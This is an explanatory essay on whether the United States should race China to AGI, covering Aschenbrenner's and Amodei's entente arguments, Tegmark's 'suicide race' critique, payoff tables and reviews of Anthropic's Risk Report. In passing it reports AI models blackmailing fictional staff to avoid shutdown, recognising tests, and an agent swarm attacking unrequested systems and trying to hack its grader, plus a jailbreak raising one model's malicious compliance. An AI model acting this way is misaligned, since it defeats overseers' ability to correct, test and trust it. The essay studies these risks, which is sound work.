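# The Case Against Racing China to AGI, and the Proposal to Cooperate Instead

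## What does racing China to AGI mean, and how did it become US policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2024, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have disagreed over whether the United States should try to build AGI before China does. Many on both sides fear that advanced AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse, but they disagree about whether an American lead or an agreed limit on AI would make that less likely.

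The race camp holds that the United States and its allies should reach AGI first, because a Chinese government that alone had it could dominate everyone else. Many in this camp also think that a democratic lead is the safest way to manage the transition to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" makes this argument, as does the entente strategy, a plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead and then offer rivals terms from a position of strength.

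Supporters of cooperation think racing is the greater danger because the winner could not control the AGI it built. They want the US and China to agree on limits and think such an agreement is possible.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Most require it to perform valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of subjects and with some autonomy, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a stricter definition, under which AGI is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from engineering to literature.

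Superintelligence usually means something more capable than AGI, AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually every task. American politicians do not distinguish between the two terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of Congress, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition covers what most people mean by AGI, so the bill would ban AGI too.

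An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an advanced system. The possible cause researchers discuss most is misalignment. A system whose goals differ from its makers' may seek power and resources, since those help with almost any goal. Alignment does not remove every danger, because a perfectly aligned AGI would still do what its owner wanted, and the owner might want to rule the world. Much of the argument about China depends on whether people think the larger danger is losing control of AGI or someone using it to seize power.

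Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls ban companies from selling certain goods abroad or require them to get a government licence first. The US government uses these controls to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

By December 2026 AI systems meet a good part of these definitions of AGI. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and by November AI had helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind. Abilities are still uneven. When Artificial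 Analysis tested language models on controlling a simulated body in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development.

### Four races under one name

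"The AI race" can refer to, among other things, a contest to reach AGI first, to have the best models now, to get one's AI into the widest use, or to put AI to military use. Kreps and colleagues did not require their contributors to use one meaning of "race", and they cite a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

The race to AGI has the most exact definition. A government races to AGI, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, if its decisions about advanced AI aim mainly at getting there before anyone else. Two priorities follow. The government avoids anything that would slow its own developers, including safety rules, and it tries to slow its competitors. The case for doing this needs four assumptions:

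- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing already, or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the second assumption fails, "race" is the wrong word, because a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic output, but no country permanently wins a "GDP race". If the winner gains no decisive advantage, other countries can still catch up.

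They set out the racer's reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 points each if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore gets more by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that order, since they think racing harms even the likely winner, but the example fairly shows why the race camp regards unilateral restraint as foolish.

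The contest over the best models is about who is ahead now, as measured by tests and rankings. President Donald Trump was referring to this contest in August 2026 when he told executives at the White House that the United States was "way ahead of number two", meaning China, as IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) reported. A single release can change who leads, and the contest has no set end.

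Adoption is a contest for users, customers and standards. A country does well when foreign hospitals, ministries and software firms build on its chips and models, and a cheap model that is slightly worse than the best can do very well. The military contest is over how armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and weapons. Armed forces can gain a great deal from systems that fall well short of AGI, and a country with the best model may still be slow to get it into service.

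People often apply a conclusion about one of these contests to another, where it seldom holds. Proof that the Chinese government has no plan to build AGI would undercut the fourth assumption in the list above, but an American general would learn nothing from it about Chinese drones. A large American lead in today's models does not show that the United States would reach AGI first, let alone that it could control the result. The same policy can even help the United States in one contest and hurt it in another. Selling advanced chips to Chinese companies expands the market for American hardware, which counts as a gain in adoption, but also gives those companies the compute they would need to compete for AGI.

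The objection about loss of control applies fully only to the race to AGI. One of the fiercest critics of that race is the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. But in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) also wants the United States to strengthen its industry, science, health care and defence with what he calls "Tool AI", and to keep its leadership for generations.

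### From a commission's advice to "Super Intelligence"

The race to AGI entered official American language through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission can make recommendations, but it has no power to spend money or give orders. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first of those ten was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

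The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and funding for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items needed for AI development a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that obliges suppliers to fill priority orders ahead of other customers'. Neither step deals with keeping an AGI under control. The Commission also asked for stronger enforcement of export controls and a task force to study how to limit China's access to advanced technology. Together, the proposals closely match the two priorities in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which are speeding up domestic development and slowing the rival's.

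All 12 commissioners approved the report, which followed six public hearings and testimony from 59 witnesses. Only one of the hearings was about emerging technologies. The report defines AGI rather loosely. The Commission described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description fits how most people use the term AGI, but the second is much closer to superintelligence. The difference matters for policy because a government might plausibly expect to manage AGI but not superintelligence. Tegmark replied the next day that the report seemed to have been written without much input from AI experts, and he called an AGI race "a suicide race".

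Two commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one. That is a good reason to care who owns an AGI that can be controlled, but it doesn't address the danger that nobody could control it. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

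By then Trump was back in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed an order that aimed to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* traces that phrase into the administration's main strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race". In the plan, Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative, and the text compares the contest to the space race.

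The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for adoption, in which whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It does not name AGI as the goal, or any single finish line of the kind that the comparison with the Moon race suggests. The administration wants to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and also to lead in using them. It promises faster permits for data centres and chip factories, wider use of AI in the Defense Department, exports of American AI to allies, tighter controls on chips, and research on control and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). AI companies were already citing the race with China when they lobbied against particular rules.

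Several Trump officials said openly that they meant a race for adoption. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, measured success by the market share of American chips and models, and in August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out wrong. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, called imminent AGI a distraction. Both remarks came before the advances of 2026 and already seem dated, but they show that an official could talk constantly about winning without meaning the Commission's race.

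The same mixture continued into 2026. In a June executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited the American lead to talent and to his refusal to burden the industry with regulation. In July his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended a reform of federal research before a House committee, saying that the country's "technological dominance cannot be taken for granted", as ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reported. More than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the reform's centrepiece, the Genesis Mission. It is a large national programme for using AI in science, not the crash effort to build AGI that the Commission had asked for.

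In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the new name covers exactly what US law already defined as AI. Kratsios got 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. When Trump first suggested the name, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out that the phrase already had a technical meaning. A federal document about super intelligence may now concern a chatbot that helps with tax forms. The renaming is also why the official talks on advanced AI that Washington and Beijing announced that month are called the SI Dialogue.

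The renaming makes American policy sound more like the Commission's advice than it is. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government states that America is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. An AI researcher would take this to mean a race to build something far beyond human ability. But further down the page, the government describes the winner as whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", lightly rewording the 2025 plan's sentence about the largest AI ecosystem. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

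Trump's own remarks go further than his administration's documents. On 20 November 2026 the Egyptian newspaper El Watan, in *ترامب* (2026), quoted him as saying that whoever wins this race wins everything. That claim makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive advantage, not just a larger share of the software market. In September, AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported, he had played down the need for such checks, said he did not want to give up the American edge over China, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. He gave few details, but people who have worried about AI catastrophe for years have made the same argument more carefully.

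## Why do some people who fear AI still want the United States to win?

Most of the argument comes from two essays from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to an Aalborg University course page. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. Both men fear AI itself as well as an authoritarian government controlling it.

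### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AGI around 2027. Once AI can do an AI researcher's work, a laboratory can run huge numbers of copies to build better AI. He thought the step from human-level to far superhuman systems might then take only months. After that, billions of automated scientists and engineers could work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

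In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of his essay about China, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even let the leader disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors and sabotaging its missiles with swarms of tiny drones. The rest of his case depends on a lead being this valuable, which other strategists doubt.

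He wrote that China's government had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but he expected it to once AI began automating software engineering and bringing in enormous revenues. China could then catch up by building more than the United States and stealing what it lacked. Chinese factories could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two or three times the American cost for the same performance. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. American laboratories had better algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key ideas or copy a finished AGI.

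Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That project would have to lock down the laboratories and protect their models from spies.

Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory is mostly a fear that it would be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order, but a dictator with superintelligence could use robots that would never refuse. Aschenbrenner says he wants a political system that can still discover and correct its mistakes because he doesn't know what the right values are, not because American values are better.

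### The entente strategy

Amodei spends most of "Machines of Loving Grace" on the good that AI could do, especially in medicine. He is less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and he expects it to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. Democracies therefore need to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. (He prefers that term to AGI, and means by it roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.) His "current guess" at how to manage this was the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It goes roughly like this:

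1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up its AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses AI to gain clear military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
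6. Its worst adversaries, by now isolated, find that they do better by accepting the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger enemy.

The incentive resembles Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition's initial advantage might be only temporary, but he thought the coalition could perhaps make it last.

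Both plans include an agreement with China, but only after China has lost the race. Aschenbrenner would offer terms once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for common safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He thought an earlier treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it. Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was bad for America's own security.

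In his 2024 passage on the entente, Amodei wanted democracies to have a lead because authoritarian governments might otherwise overpower them and would be free to abuse their own people. Neither reason concerns whether the AI itself is safe. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and Amodei took up that argument in 2026.

### The lead as a safety budget

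Aschenbrenner expects that developers will have to slow down at some critical moment. They might need to wait six months during the rapid improvement from AGI to superintelligence, or move a large share of their compute from new capabilities to alignment research. They can do either without being overtaken only if they are far enough ahead.

A developer that is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival can spend 6 months on safety and still finish 6 months before it. A developer that is only 2 months ahead and takes the same pause finishes 4 months after its rival. If its leaders believe the rival's victory would be a disaster, they will probably skip the pause, however worried they are about their own system. The rival's leaders, who are just as afraid of losing, will skip theirs too. This is why someone can fear AI and still want one side to be well ahead. Aschenbrenner says that having a lead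 of two years rather than two months "could easily make all the difference".

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei bases the same argument on chips. Denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He thinks this can work for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips and equipment.

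A country can get a lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and the two have different effects on safety. Suppose China will reach superintelligence in 36 months whatever the United States does. An American developer that insists on finishing first then has at most 36 months for safety work. If it could finish in 24 months, it has 12 months to spare. If it speeds up so that it could finish in 18, it has 18 months to spare, but the deadline is still month 36. It has more time to study a very advanced model, but no more time overall. Export controls that delay China until month 48 would add a year. So the entente's third step does more for safety than its second, and a developer that speeds up and then doesn't pause makes matters worse.

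Time with advanced models may still be valuable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a month of safety work late in the process is worth more than a month early on. That would give a developer some reason to get close to the dangerous point quickly and then wait, though stopping there would take a great deal of discipline.

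A rival that steals the leading model catches up immediately, and the leader loses the extra time it had to work on safety. This is why Aschenbrenner treats security at the laboratories as urgent.

### What the argument assumes

The case for a lead as a source of safety depends on five premises:

- AGI is near.
- China will not stop if the United States does.
- Developers can solve alignment in the time that the lead buys.
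- The leader will actually spend its lead on safety.
- The winner will not abuse its power.

The first premise has held up well. A date of 2027 seemed extreme to many people in 2024 and is now close to what serious forecasters expect. These essays give less evidence for the second premise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if democratic ones stopped, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. That is a general argument about incentives, and he offered little evidence about what the Chinese government plans. Aschenbrenner told his readers to assume an all-out Chinese effort, which may be prudent but is not evidence of one.

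Aschenbrenner and Amodei both concede that alignment is a serious problem. Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem". He believes researchers can solve it, but says things could easily go wrong while AI is improving rapidly, and that failure could be catastrophic. Amodei wrote that there was ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Models from other leading companies often did the same. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result may not mean much. Amodei rejects theoretical arguments that disaster is inevitable or even probable, and he was optimistic that a mix of better training, methods for looking inside models, and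 laws could address the risk.

Neither author shows how long alignment would take. Aschenbrenner's six months is an illustration, and Amodei's later figure of "an extra year or two" is a judgment. If alignment takes ten years, a 12-month lead would help little, and the winner would be the first to reach disaster. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the 2024 forecasts have fared, Dubach finds that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. Dubach also notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories works only if AI stays controllable.

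Competition inside the United States weakens the fourth premise. A company that is 12 months ahead of China may be only one month ahead of another company in San Francisco, so it could not use the national lead to pause for six months without falling behind its rival. Aschenbrenner's government project would solve this by putting the work under one authority. Amodei wanted a common legal framework for companies in democratic countries, but he admitted in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made. Without one of these arrangements, companies might use much of the lead to release products faster.

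Amodei worries that even a democratic winner could abuse its power. Among the actors he feared most, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. A handful of people might command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, which would remove the usual check on a coup. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he added that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. These safeguards are sensible, but they would have to be in place before anyone won. Aschenbrenner says less about the danger at home, and hopes that America can rely on the wisdom of those who wrote its constitution.

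### From "untenable" to a slowdown

For more than a year after his 2024 essay, Amodei's public position hardly changed. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called for democracies to lead in AI and govern the chip supply chain, and asked governments to pay more attention to the risks from autonomous systems. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

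Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, estimated that the United States led China by several months or more, and that it might extend this to 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic wanted a longer lead because it thought a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also doubted that Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

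Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but expected them to go best when the United States was far ahead. It also objected to the word "race" because it saw no finish line. Its view is milder than Aschenbrenner's, although Amodei has warned that the leader in AI might use its AI to build better AI and widen its lead.

In June, Amodei described the coalition again. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which included a ban on AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. He also now wanted binding rules at home, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models and the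 government could block the release of a dangerous one.

The larger change came in September, when Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

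He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and each side could check the other's compliance. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses.

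Amodei had accepted the slowdown that he called untenable eight months earlier, but he still wanted the United States to stay ahead. He said in an essay that pacing could preserve the American lead. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days.

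He now needed China's cooperation, probably because the lead over China was too short for the slowdown he wanted. He hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for alignment, but in May his company had been sure of a lead of only several months. The difference would have to come from export controls that widened the gap or from China slowing down as well. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, so they might slow down somewhat if the Americans did, but nobody knows by how much. Aschenbrenner's plan to put off a deal until victory is certain looks much less safe if the leader has to pause before then.

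In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

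## Why do critics call it a suicide race?

The term "suicide race" comes from Max Tegmark. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which calls the entente strategy a delusion, he wrote that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, while in a suicide race both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He thinks a race to AGI would be a suicide race because the winner could not control what it had built.

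His argument has three steps:

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
2. If the West races to build it, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. An AGI that nobody controls will take power from every government, including the one that built it.

If all three are true, Americans have no reason to care who wins. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner share his fear of an AI takeover and differ from him mainly in predicting that they will keep control.

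### Why Tegmark expects the winner to lose control

Tegmark thinks building thinking machines has turned out to be easier than understanding brains, just as engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a mechanical bird. So a company can make a very capable system while knowing little about what goes on inside it.

Tegmark describes two ways of making AGI safe. Developers could find a way to control a system much smarter than they are, perhaps by proving mathematically what it can and cannot do. Or they could align it, so that its goals are good and stay good while it improves itself far beyond human level. His group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would manage either in time.

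Most of what companies called alignment in 2024 was only training chatbots not to say harmful things, which is different from training them out of having harmful goals. Tegmark compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with a memory, tools for running code, and other programs, which fairly describes today's AI agents. He thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

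Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said he would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because a company that lost the race would still want its rival's AGI to be under control, and so would have no reason to hide the method. But he overlooked another reason for secrecy. One person who replied to him had withheld the details of a plan because explaining how to align AI agents meant explaining how to build them.

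The essay covers cutting corners much more briefly. Tegmark writes that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, which in turn virtually guarantees carelessness on both sides. He notes that the leading companies spent far less on control than on capabilities and that members of their safety teams kept resigning in protest. This evidence is about commercial rivalry in 2024, and he offers little about how Beijing would react to an American race.

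He does not expect the two governments to trust each other. He predicted at a technology conference in Lisbon that November that each would stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AGI simply to stay in charge. "They like their power," he said of China's leaders, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024). Each country would adopt its own national safety standards, as it did for medicines and aeroplanes. The two would start to worry together about North Korea only after that, and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium until someone had solved the control problem.

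### The replies on LessWrong

Tegmark's essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years, and he answered several of the comments. Many readers agreed with his criticism of the entente but thought he had not shown that the race was suicidal.

Some commenters said that plans for alignment do exist. One proposed training a model on large sets of artificial examples of human values before it became clever enough to fool the people grading it. Another proposed having an AI agent compare the likely results of any major action with a written set of principles, and repeatedly reminding it of its instructions. That commenter concluded that "it's not clearly a suicide race", but admitted that having a plan is only the start of showing that a system is safe.

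Tegmark replied that these plans came with no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he thought it would be crazy to ask for less from AGI. Another reader objected that engineers can measure an aeroplane's tolerances, but that scoring an AI's trustworthiness would be like giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. That may well be true, but it is hardly reassuring, because governments would then have to decide about AGI without a numerical limit on the risk.

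Other replies concerned dictatorship. The commenter Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than an AI catastrophe, which would explain why he wants democracies to win. Tegmark answered that even someone with those beliefs should not build an AGI that nobody can control. He is right if control is nearly hopeless, but someone who thinks the winner has an 80% chance of keeping control can reasonably disagree. Another reader noted that the two sides may agree that permanent dictatorship is likely if somebody keeps control of AGI, and disagree only about whether anybody will.

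One commenter explained why a developer might accept nearly everything Tegmark says about the danger and race anyway. The developer might expect to build AGI inside a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, test ways to control it, and release nothing until they worked. It would also want to know what its enemies were about to have, so that its government could decide which treaties to seek. The more dangerous AGI sounds, the harder such a developer will race to get one to study, so warnings would backfire unless someone convinced the developer that the AGI would escape from the laboratory.

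The hardest question for Tegmark was what the United States should do if China raced anyway. A commenter called Akash asked whether any evidence would make him support the entente strategy. Tegmark repeated that neither government would want to disempower itself, and said leaders had not yet understood this because of a well-funded disinformation campaign. He didn't say what he would do if he was wrong about China.

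Another reader saw a problem with relying on self-interest. A government might accept some chance of a runaway AGI if it thought the alternative was its rival's victory. It could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its army. For both countries to stop, they would need either a way to check on each other or a shared belief that AGI is uncontrollable, and people disagree about whether it is.

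Another comment put the point in terms of game theory. If Washington is confident that Beijing will race whatever happens, it may do better by racing too, even if an AI takeover is very likely. Simple arithmetic supports this counterintuitive conclusion.

### An example with numbers

Suppose two countries can each race to AGI or hold back. A country gets 100 points if it wins the race and keeps control of AGI, and −50 if its rival does. If anyone loses control, both countries get −1,000. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are illustrative.

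Take first the case where the chance of losing control, *p*, is the same whoever races. If both countries race and the winner keeps control, each gets an average of 25 points (half of 100 plus half of −50). A country that faces a racing rival therefore expects:

- 25(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* if it races too
- −50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* if it holds back

Racing scores 75(1 − *p*) more than holding back, where *p* is the chance of losing control, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. Even if *p* is 90%, racing gives −897.5 and holding back gives −905. Holding back does nothing to prevent the disaster, because the rival builds AGI anyway, and it gives up the country's own chance of winning.

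The result is different when the rival holds back. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, while holding back as well guarantees 50. Holding back is better when *p* is above about 4.5%.

The table gives one country's expected points in three cases. In the last one, two racers are more likely to lose control than one.

| | 2% risk | 10% risk | 10% if one races, 20% if both do |
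|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 78 | −10 | −10 |
| Its rival races alone | −69 | −145 | −145 |
| Both race | 4.5 | −77.5 | −180 |

At a risk of 2%, this is the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. At 10%, each country does best by racing if its rival races and holding back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay in their places. Each country would much prefer that both hold back, but it needs some reason to believe that the other will.

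In the last column, holding back is better whatever the rival does. If one country racing alone carries a 10% risk, a country facing a racing rival gets −145 by holding back. Joining gives a worse result once racing together raises the risk above about 16.6%. Tegmark's claim about cutting corners therefore matters a great deal, because if competition makes AGI much more dangerous, a country has a selfish reason to stay out of the race even when its rival won't.

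His conclusion can also hold under another set of assumptions. Suppose the risk is 10% however many countries race, and that China will certainly race if the United States does, as Tegmark believes. If the United States holds back, restraint is the better bet when the chance that China holds back too is more than about 35%. If the risk is 50%, a chance of about 7% is enough. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous should therefore be willing to try restraint even when China seems unlikely to do the same.

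However dangerous AGI is, anyone arguing that the United States should hold back must also show either that racing adds to the risk or that a rival can be brought to stop. Tegmark asserts both claims, but his critics on LessWrong were right to say that he hadn't proved them.

The example treats the two countries as equally careful, which the race camp would dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If a Chinese developer racing alone carried a 20% risk because it was less careful, the United States would do better by staying out only if a joint race raised the risk above about 26%. But Amodei's point also helps Tegmark, because if the risk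 depends on care, rushing increases it.

### Can anyone control advanced AI yet?

In 2024 people had to argue about controlling AI mostly in theory. By the end of 2026 they had real systems to examine, and the evidence so far suggests that the ability to control AI is lagging behind its capabilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the most thorough argument that a leading developer's models are safe. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. It expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of what remains. The report also lists ways this argument could be wrong. For example, a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models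 grow, and models may detect tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

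The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They did not find a dangerously misaligned model, but their main reason for calm was that the models are still weak. If weakness is mainly what keeps models safe, they become less safe as they improve, and developers are trying to improve them as fast as they can.

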